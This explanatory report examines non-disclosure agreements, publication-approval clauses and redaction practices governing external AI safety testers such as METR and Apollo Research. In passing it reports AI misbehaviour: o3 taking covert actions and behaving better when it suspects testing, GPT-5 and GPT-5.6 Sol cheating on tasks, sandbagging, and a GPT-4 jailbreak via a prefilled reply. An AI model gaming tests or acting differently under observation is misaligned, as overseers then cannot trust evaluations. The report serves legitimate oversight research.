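# Non-disclosure agreements and publication rights for external AI safety testers

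## Who tests AI systems from outside, and why are they asked to keep secrets?

In external safety testing, people who do not work for the company that built an AI model examine it for risks. AI developers have their own safety staff, but they also let outsiders test their models, often before the public can use them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has done so since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). The testers look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or computer intrusion, and for ways around the safeguards that should block them. More recently, they have also looked for signs that a model would deceive the people supervising it.

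Much of this testing is voluntary. The developer chooses the testers and decides what to show them. Before showing them anything confidential, it usually has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal information it defines as confidential. What a tester may publish, when, and with whose consent also depends on its agreement with the developer.

### The testers

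Some testers are individuals. In 2023 OpenAI invited specialists in fields from chemistry to child safety to join a paid network of "red teamers", who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A member might work as little as five hours a year. Members worked under an NDA, and OpenAI warned applicants that projects might stay confidential indefinitely, though it had published many red-teaming findings in the past. A newer programme, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offers a $50,000 prize for a "universal jailbreak" in biology, a general method of defeating the model's safeguards across a set of dangerous questions. Accepted applicants sign an NDA that covers every prompt, every answer from the model, every finding and all correspondence.

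According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), domain experts in biology tried their own scenarios on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, then scored how useful the systems' guidance would be to an expert and to a novice.

Organisations that make formal assessments, usually called evaluators, bring their own methods. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab. Commercial evaluators include Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which tests hacking ability, and Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers' safety practices, asked OpenAI about outside testing, the company named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, along with the American and British government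 institutes.

The government institutes have their own agreements with AI developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that these provided for access to major new models before and after release. The institute's British counterpart had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024.

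Finally, some researchers open an account like any other customer and test the public product. They may never speak to the developer.

Whether an evaluator accepts payment is only a partial guide to its independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no payment, according to its *Featured Research*, but it has accepted model access and usage credits from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Even an evaluator that refuses a fee needs the developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model.

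An outside tester's claim to publish also depends on the purpose of the work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's own tests, outsiders who examine its safety claims by different methods, and outsiders who supply expertise for internal use. A specialist hired to help design an internal test has a weaker claim to publish than an evaluator whose name lends credibility to a public statement about safety.

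### What testers need to see

A researcher with an ordinary account can find out whether a released product's safeguards hold, but will find it much harder to learn what the model could do without them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards hide the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that usage caps can leave a tester with too few trials for reliable statistics. Testing that starts on release day also comes too late to affect the decision to release.

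Evaluators therefore ask for checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during its development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. But Ahmad and colleagues note that results from a checkpoint can be out of date once the developer has improved the model or added safeguards.

Some evaluators also get a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. If the public version doesn't explain how to make a toxin, it may be unable to, or it may have been trained to refuse. Testing the helpful-only version shows which. Other evaluators need the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its final answer. This text can show that a model is underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

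Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues for giving testers more access to models. Models now sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. In an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI, o3 took covert actions 13.2% of the time. When the researchers removed the passages of reasoning in which it speculated about being tested, the rate rose to 24.2%. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers could not run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning. Test awareness may also be missing from the written reasoning. Anthropic's examination of its Mythos Preview model found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but these results suggest that a tester who sees only a model's answers can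 miss a good deal.

These depths of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, the tester queries the model and reads its output, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, and may allow some retraining on the tester's own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues treat testing time separately from depth of access, and it is often short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, yet Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

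Some testers also see the developer's internal records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, with an escort on site and on devices that stayed in the building. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer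 data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits.

Each of these steps improves the evidence. Each also puts more of what the tester knows under the NDA.

### Confidentiality, trade secrets and criticism

The scope of an NDA depends on how it defines "confidential". The definition can cover more than documents and conversations. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, so testers may have to keep their own results secret.

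Trade secret law is one reason for many NDAs. In the United States, a trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. EU law defines it similarly. Protection requires no registration and has no fixed term, but it ends if the secret becomes generally known. If a developer described its training methods to visitors without requiring confidentiality, a court could conclude that it had not taken reasonable measures, and the developer could lose its claim against a rival that later copied the methods. So a developer's lawyers have reason to ask for an NDA even from a tester the company trusts.

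Unlike an NDA, a non-disparagement clause forbids the signer to criticise the company, even if the criticism uses no confidential information. A tester bound only by an NDA may still say, based on public facts, that a product is dangerous and its maker careless. But an NDA can have a similar effect when everything an evaluator knows about an unreleased model came through confidential access, because the evaluator cannot explain why it is worried without revealing that information.

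### What developers want to protect

In negotiations, developers stress competition more than any other reason for secrecy. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published by The Indian Express). The concern has a technical basis. Charnock and colleagues describe how an outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it returns, and add that an evaluator who reviews several companies may pass on know-how without meaning to.

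Security is another reason for secrecy. A tester who has studied the filters that block dangerous requests knows where they fail, and an attacker could use that knowledge. The findings themselves may also contain dangerous technical detail. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and a transcript from a biology test may name specific pathogens. Developers also want to protect unannounced products. A report on an unreleased model reveals that the model exists and how good it is, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that testers who see the model early gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

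The same fact can be both a secret and evidence of risk. For example, a weakness in a monitoring system is sensitive for as long as an attacker could use it, but an evaluator of that system ought to report it. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

### Degrees of control over publication

Developers have settled that conflict in several ways. Arranged from most control to least, the possibilities are these:

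1. Full approval right: the developer can stop the text from appearing. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June.
2. Redaction that the evaluator may not mention: the developer removes specified information, and the evaluator cannot tell readers that it did. METR and Redwood accepted this for their summer review at OpenAI, as CNA reported.
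3. Redaction that the evaluator may disclose: the developer can still remove information, but the evaluator can say so and object. Anthropic's October agreement with METR works this way, according to NDTV.
4. Notice only: the developer sees a draft and may comment, but cannot block it. Participants in the Frontier Risk Report received METR's draft one week before the planned publication date.
5. No prior review: the tester publishes without showing the developer anything. A researcher who tests the public product with an ordinary account, and has no agreement with the developer, is in this position.

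Actual agreements mix these steps. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the report as a whole, but each decided which of its own non-public information could be included. Each could also withdraw before approving that information, without the public finding out. A single developer may also set different terms for different evaluators. NDTV reported that Anthropic planned three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier would need approval to publish, while those in the upper two could publish without it, subject to redactions that they could publicly challenge.

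The scale ranks a developer's legal power, even if the developer barely uses it. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the GPT-5.6 Sol post only for confidential material, and METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. It still told readers that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

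### When the system card is the only account

If a tester cannot publish, the public learns of its work only if the developer chooses to report it. Developers usually do so in the system card, a report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests that they publish when they release the model. OpenAI's system cards, for example, have included summaries of outside evaluators' work, but the developer writes those summaries. Ahmad and colleagues say a developer "might choose" to disclose information such as the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced its decisions.

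A developer that chooses which results to report can choose badly, or in its own favour. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it might report only its best runs, or only results obtained with the safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak. Outside access lets an evaluator check for this, but readers benefit only if the evaluator can tell them what it found.

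The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows how much the details matter. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR published both figures and said it regarded neither as a robust measurement. It needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post.

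## What do testers' contracts say about publication?

OpenAI's contracts give it the power to approve what testers publish. On 19 November 2025 OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with organisations that assess models before release. It called them illustrative and did not say which testers had signed which wording. The research licence lets the tester publish under certain conditions, the confidentiality clause defines what the tester must keep secret, and the time-limit clause ends that duty in some cases, mainly after two years.

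The excerpts appear to come from at least two agreements. The research licence and the confidentiality clause call the tester a "Supplier" to OpenAI, while the time-limit clause calls it a "Researcher" or a "Receiving Party". The agreements' terms also differ, so a tester's freedom to publish depends on which version it signed.

### The research licence

Under the research licence, the tester "retains, or OpenAI licenses back", the right to use its own work, which the contract calls "Supplier Work Product". The phrase "licenses back" suggests that in some agreements OpenAI owns the results and the tester publishes them under a licence from OpenAI. The excerpts do not define "Supplier Work Product", but it presumably covers whatever the tester creates or discovers during testing, such as prompts, transcripts, scores and written findings.

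The tester may use this work for research, academic publication, science or education if it meets three conditions:

1. The use is not commercial.
2. It discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has given written permission in advance.
3. The tester submits it to OpenAI and receives written approval before any publication or disclosure.

A tester has to satisfy all three. Even a paper with every confidential detail removed needs approval, and because the approval must be in writing, a tester who hears nothing back cannot publish. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't list the grounds on which it may refuse. In the post that accompanies them, OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after such a review. Those reports are some evidence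 that testers can get approval. But the published wording doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, although unpublished parts of the contracts might.

The ban on commercial use matters most to companies that sell evaluations. An academic article clearly qualifies as research, but a paid briefing for an insurer or a case study meant to attract clients may not. The excerpts contain no definition that would settle the question.

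### What counts as confidential

The confidentiality clause covers any information about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester receives or can access while doing the work. It also covers the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement.

The confidentiality clause covers work product, so a tester's findings are confidential from the moment they exist, whichever model they concern. It also covers the agreement's own terms, so a tester whose report has gaps may be unable to quote the terms that caused them. The passages OpenAI published are presumably no longer confidential, since the clause exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the tester. It also exempts information that the tester already held or received from someone entitled to share it.

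The tester must keep all other information confidential and may not use it "in any way, commercially or otherwise" except to perform its services for OpenAI. The duty also extends to the tester's staff. OpenAI's general rules for its suppliers, *Supplier security measures*, require a supplier to have its personnel sign a confidentiality agreement or to place them under equivalent obligations. Those rules are not specific to safety testing, but they would apply to a tester whose contract makes it a supplier.

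The research licence has its own, more specific confidentiality terms, which cover OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work product the tester created or discovered by using them. A non-public model is one that OpenAI has not released to the general public "at the time of Supplier's proposed publication date". The definition expressly includes versions and snapshots.

The choice of date helps testers. If an evaluator tests a secret snapshot in March and OpenAI releases it in May, a paper planned for June concerns a public model, so the results are no longer confidential on this ground. They may still be confidential on another ground, because the licence introduces its list with the words "without limitation".

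This definition is hard to reconcile with the confidentiality clause. If one contract contains both, the clause makes all work product confidential, including results from publicly available models, and the definition of a non-public model has very little effect. A tester could argue that the licence should prevail because it is the more specific provision. OpenAI has not said whether the two passages come from the same contract.

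### The two-year limit

The time-limit clause is more generous, ending the duty of confidentiality for each piece of information two years after its disclosure. The exception is trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets.

The clause also lifts the duty from information in a non-commercial research or academic publication if OpenAI has approved the information in writing, or if the information results from a version of OpenAI's technology that is generally available to the public. The second exception requires no approval, whereas the research licence requires approval for every publication of work product. Under a parenthesis in the time-limit clause, results from versions that OpenAI did not make generally available do not qualify.

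Another exemption in the time-limit clause covers independent discovery. Suppose one team at an evaluator finds a weakness in an unreleased model, and a separate team with no access to OpenAI's secrets finds the same weakness by other means. The second team's finding is exempt if the evaluator can document how it arose. The confidentiality clause has no such exemption. The time-limit clause also permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, if the tester tries to limit them and lets the other party take part in the proceeding.

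### One flaw under each excerpt

Suppose that in March 2026 an evaluator tests an unreleased snapshot of an OpenAI model and finds that a certain phrasing makes it abandon its refusals. In May OpenAI releases the finished model. It never releases the snapshot. The evaluator wants to describe the flaw in a non-commercial research paper, and nobody else has made it public. Read separately, the three excerpts give these answers:

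| What the evaluator wants to publish | Research licence | Confidentiality clause | Time-limit clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026: the flaw in the snapshot | Only with written approval | Not without OpenAI's consent | Only with written approval |
| June 2026: the flaw in the snapshot | Only with written approval | Not without OpenAI's consent | Only with written approval |
| June 2026: the same flaw, found again in the released model | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |
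| March 2029: the flaw in the snapshot | Only with written approval | Not without OpenAI's consent | Probably, unless it is a trade secret |

The release in May does not affect the snapshot result. The research licence refers to versions and snapshots separately, and this snapshot has never been released. This suggests that an evaluator could not treat the snapshot as public just because it is an early part of a model that is now public. The time-limit clause rules out that argument entirely.

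So in June the evaluator's best course is to try the phrasing on the released model. If it works, the new transcript is not the output of a non-public model. The research licence still requires approval if the transcript counts as work product, but it arguably doesn't when the test is run after the job has ended, on an ordinary customer account. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) support that reading. They describe its terms as letting evaluators publish without prior approval once a model is out, as long as they ran their evaluation independently on the deployed model.

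Read literally, the confidentiality clause could also prohibit the repeat test. It bars the evaluator from using confidential information for anything except the services it performs for OpenAI, and the evaluator knows which phrasing to try only because of what it learned in March. OpenAI's survey answer to the institute suggests that it would not read the clause so strictly, but a survey answer protects the evaluator less than a sentence in the contract would.

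After repeating a successful test on the released model, the evaluator can report the flaw, but it needs approval to say that it found the same flaw two months before the release and told OpenAI. Without that approval, readers won't learn that the company released a model with a known weakness.

If the flaw is gone by May, the evaluator can't publish anything on its own. OpenAI could fairly object to a paper about the flaw, since customers might think it still exists. But a record of serious problems that testers found and the developer fixed would help outsiders judge whether the testing works.

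By March 2029 the excerpts lead to very different results. The research licence and the confidentiality clause, as published, contain no end date. The time-limit clause would normally have ended the duty a year earlier. It counts two years from the "disclosure" of the information, but that word fits a document OpenAI hands over better than a flaw the tester discovers, so the start date is somewhat uncertain. In this example, the two years have passed whether they began when OpenAI gave access to the snapshot or when the flaw appeared. The trade-secret exception is harder to apply. The bare fact that an abandoned snapshot could be tricked probably has little value to a competitor three years later, but an explanation that reveals how OpenAI trained the model might still have some. The clause also begins by disclaiming any grant of a "right or license", so an evaluator that no longer owes secrecy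 might still need permission to reprint a report that OpenAI owns.

The evaluator could be freed early if a third party publishes the flaw or OpenAI describes it in the system card, because neither the confidentiality clause nor the time-limit clause protects information that has become public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say on what goes into a system card, but that it shows evaluators its summary of their findings before release so they can confirm the facts, and agrees with them on the excerpts it prints.

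### Other developers

No comparable contract text is known from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. What the public has instead is mostly second-hand. For its 2025 comparison the Future of Life Institute drew on the companies' survey answers and public documents, and recorded these terms for testing before release:

| Developer | Publication terms recorded in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
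| OpenAI | Same wording, with prior approval required for work done under NDA before release |
| Google DeepMind | No publication right recorded; the company's own experts write the reports |
| Meta | "Not Mentioned" |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without prior approval once the model is out |

The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI use almost the same words, probably because the companies chose from a list of answers. "Review and possible redaction" leaves out the most important point, which is whether the developer may remove only specified secrets or may stop the whole report. OpenAI also has a full approval right. Whether Anthropic and xAI can stop a report is unclear from their entries.

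Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as its outside testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce the findings, compared them with its own investigations, and then published its own summary of them. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR, which covers evaluators working inside the company, has separate terms.

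Google DeepMind's testers have less of a public voice. They choose their own methods, and the company pays them for their time. They then give their analyses and raw data to Google DeepMind, whose experts rate the severity of the findings and write the reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of AI companies, notes that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessment without naming the assessors. In those cases, a journalist or researcher who doubts the company's account does not know whom to ask.

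xAI did not name its testers either. But it told the institute that it had released the same version of the model that went through the final round of safety evaluations. That would matter a good deal under a definition like OpenAI's, which ties confidentiality to the version tested: results from that final round would concern a public model as soon as xAI released it. xAI has not since updated its answers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered that year's survey, and xAI failed to submit one for the first time since the first edition.

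Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported the most permissive publication rule in the table. As worded, it applies to any evaluation once the model is released, including one done before release. The entry names only one outside organisation, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is under a government ministry, so independent critics may have made little use of the rule.

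A company may accept terms for a particular project that differ from its usual ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites METR's Frontier Risk Report, which METR could publish without the approval of the four participating developers. This arrangement differed from the wording OpenAI had published only months before.

### Terms for individuals

Individual testers usually have less bargaining power than an organisation whose name a developer wants in its system card. OpenAI took applications for its Red Teaming Network until December 2023. Joining the network does not restrict a member's own research or other publications, but project work falls under an NDA and may have to stay confidential indefinitely. The terms for project work are harsher than the time-limit clause, under which an organisation can expect most information to stop being confidential after two years. The call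 for applications describes no procedure for members to request permission to publish.

OpenAI's submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still directs readers to the network's page. It reports that more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o and had access to various snapshots over several months before the release. If OpenAI's definition of a non-public model applied to these testers, much of what they saw would have stayed confidential after the launch, because it came from snapshots that the public never used.

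Their findings can still reach the public through OpenAI. As Ahmad and colleagues describe, GPT-4o's red teamers discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted, and OpenAI reported this in the system card. The same paper suggests a practical reason to keep other findings secret. OpenAI uses red teamers' prompts as the basis for automated tests of later models, and publishing the prompts could spoil those tests because they might end up in a future model's training data.

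The best-known dispute over a red teamer's silence predates the network. Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, got early access to GPT-4 in August 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He asked to join the safety review and spent about two months on it. The account of how it ended comes from Labenz himself, who told it a year later in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and in a podcast that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, rebroadcast with an interview.

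Labenz said the group had about 30 members, half of them active, and that OpenAI gave them little guidance. It told them not to run benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, so he entered benchmark questions one at a time by hand. The first version of GPT-4 he saw would help with anything. A later version, which OpenAI described as a safety edition, refused a blunt question about how to kill as many people as possible, but answered it after he typed a few friendly words as the start of its reply. He thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release but worried about its successor, and he asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for release and had a plan to control stronger models. Staff said they could not discuss it.

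Labenz told them he would in that case have to speak to someone more senior, and they did not forbid it. He first consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. Meanwhile, another red teamer had reported Labenz's conversations to OpenAI. The team running the project called him, said it had heard he was talking to people outside the company, and removed him. The board member later wrote that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

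As Labenz recounts the call, the team described his conversations as inappropriate but did not cite a contract clause. The 2025 excerpts were not his terms, but they help show what was at issue. Under their confidentiality clause, describing an unannounced model to friends would be a disclosure, even if the friends were discreet. A conversation with a member of OpenAI's own board would be much easier to defend. OpenAI also understandably wanted to keep an unannounced product secret, and Labenz believes the red teamer who reported him feared that news of such a powerful model would intensify the race between developers.

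His account is limited as evidence because he tells only his side and admits that repeated recollection may have distorted his memory of the meeting with the board member. But he is not hostile to OpenAI. He came to think that he had seen an early and unrepresentative stage of its work, and he gave the company credit for launching ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards. He also advised OpenAI to tell red teamers more about its plans, since people who see alarming behaviour and get no explanation are more likely to take their concerns outside the company. He says OpenAI replied that it had learned from the first round and would do some things differently.

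OpenAI ended Labenz's access but did not sue him or threaten to. He still kept the story to himself for a year, partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with the company. Testers who depend on a developer for future access have a reason to stay quiet even if their contract allows them to publish.

### When the relationship is secret

A contract can let an organisation publish its results but stop it from telling readers who paid for the work. This happened to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, with FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. FrontierMath is not a safety test, but the same problem can arise in safety testing.

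OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission to reveal this before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December.

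o3's result on FrontierMath was a highlight of that announcement. OpenAI reported a score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. The first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned OpenAI. The fifth, which came out on the day of the announcement, thanked the company for its support. It did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

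The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that even the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The more than 60 contributors had signed their own NDAs to keep the problems secret, and according to the post, most believed that only Epoch would ever have them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch's contract had "specifically prevented" it from disclosing the source of its funding and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

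Epoch later said that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though not which one. Epoch told only some of them, so the contract does not fully explain the nondisclosure.

None of this proves o3's score was wrong. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Epoch was still preparing those problems. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by using the scores to decide which experimental models to develop further. One commenter considered the secret funding fairly minor and the privileged access to the problems much more serious.

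Because of the secrecy, readers could not weigh any of this when the score appeared. Someone who knew that OpenAI owned the test could have asked about training, or waited for an independent run. OpenAI's confidentiality clause could cause the same problem for a safety evaluation. It makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester allowed to publish its results could still be unable to tell readers what its client had paid for, owned or withheld. Epoch has since promised to disclose sponsorship and data access for its benchmarks, and to tell contributors about both before they take part.

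## How much control have developers kept over published evaluations?

OpenAI's contracts set out what the company may do to a tester's report. The best evidence of how developers have used such powers comes from METR, which often attaches a note to its publications describing the confidentiality terms and any changes resulting from the developer's review. These notes can't cover reports that a developer blocked altogether, and the public might never learn that such reports existed.

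### The 2023 pilots

METR first evaluated models for developers in early 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. According to METR's *Updates*, it was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave METR several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let it fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). METR also did not see the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgment would require testing the final model with fine-tuning.

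Some people still took this for an audit. METR later wrote that nobody should think it had audited either model. All of the work was under NDA, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would influence the decision to release.

METR can avoid such terms by testing models after release, without the developer's help, but it has seldom done so. It lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and it carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen series. METR needed nobody's approval for those three, but it also had no developer to ask how the models had been trained.

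### OpenAI's approval in 2025

By the time METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it was asking for information as well as access to the model. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that could make the test results misleading, such as whether the company had trained the model to hide an ability. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence in the results. METR also had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which found many cases of cheating.

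OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, afterwards listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong:

- further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist
- some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the final report came out

Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a document not meant as robust formal oversight. But the redactions made the conclusions harder to check, because readers got less of the checklist and the reasoning, which METR had relied on as evidence. The Future of Life Institute recorded in its comparison of developers that METR "has published the full report". The published report was METR's own rather than a summary by OpenAI, but it omitted some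 of what METR had written.

The next review concerned gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI planned to release for anyone to download and modify. A malicious user could retrain such a model, so OpenAI first retrained it for harmful purposes itself to see how dangerous it could become. METR reviewed the experiment's method and made 17 recommendations. It published an account of its review in October 2025, again with OpenAI's approval.

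OpenAI had set the scope of the review in advance. It covered only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days with obtainable data. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, and OpenAI may have counted one that METR classed as only partly addressed.

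That one was the recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for deciding when a model's capability counts as "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it set them. METR's draft had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier version on this point. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers the contents of unpublished drafts confidential.

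METR said the edit did not change its conclusions, and the criticism of OpenAI's thresholds stayed in. But the edit removed supporting detail on the one urgent matter METR was still dissatisfied with. Outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier draft made OpenAI look better or worse. They only know the comparison existed because METR was able to mention its removal.

In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams again had to approve the text. This time METR published a dated account of its access:

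- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint.
- 7 November: it received a second checkpoint, which OpenAI later said was the final one.
- 12 November: OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

Readers can use the dates to judge how rushed the work was. METR collected the main results after the warning, so it had about two days before it was due to show OpenAI a draft.

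METR also published a summary of OpenAI's answers to the checklist and said that it had not verified them. In one entry, it said only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about METR's assumptions. Those assumptions supported an important part of the risk assessment, an upper limit of 20 hours on the length of tasks that OpenAI's models might complete with a 50% success rate six months later. METR said the information made it more confident in the limit, but readers can't check this because the information is confidential.

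### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic asked METR to review a written argument rather than test a model before release. The argument was Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests. Anthropic also answered an assurance checklist and let METR interview staff who had not seen the company's answers, though METR had completed only one such interview when it published. METR also had permission to ask Apollo Research what Apollo had observed in an early version of Opus 4. Evaluators bound by separate NDAs may be unable to discuss their findings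 with each other without such permission.

Some of the most useful results came before publication. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its plans. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems in its report in the meantime. A reader who saw only the final list would underestimate how much the review had changed Anthropic's report.

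Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a mutual NDA, made no changes, and agreed to link to it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released METR's text alongside Anthropic's own report and internal review in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but it did disclose that Anthropic had reported limited training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning.

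Anthropic also invited METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own report. METR checked how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether they concealed anything relevant to a disagreement. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise one redacted passage about how the company had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models. Anthropic added some of the missing information to the public version.

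METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same test to five redacted passages about Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that disclosing the passages would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little from them, but that part of one could probably be published. Anthropic had labelled one passage as redacted for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. This kind of check is valuable because a redaction label is of little use to readers if nobody outside the developer has seen the redacted text.

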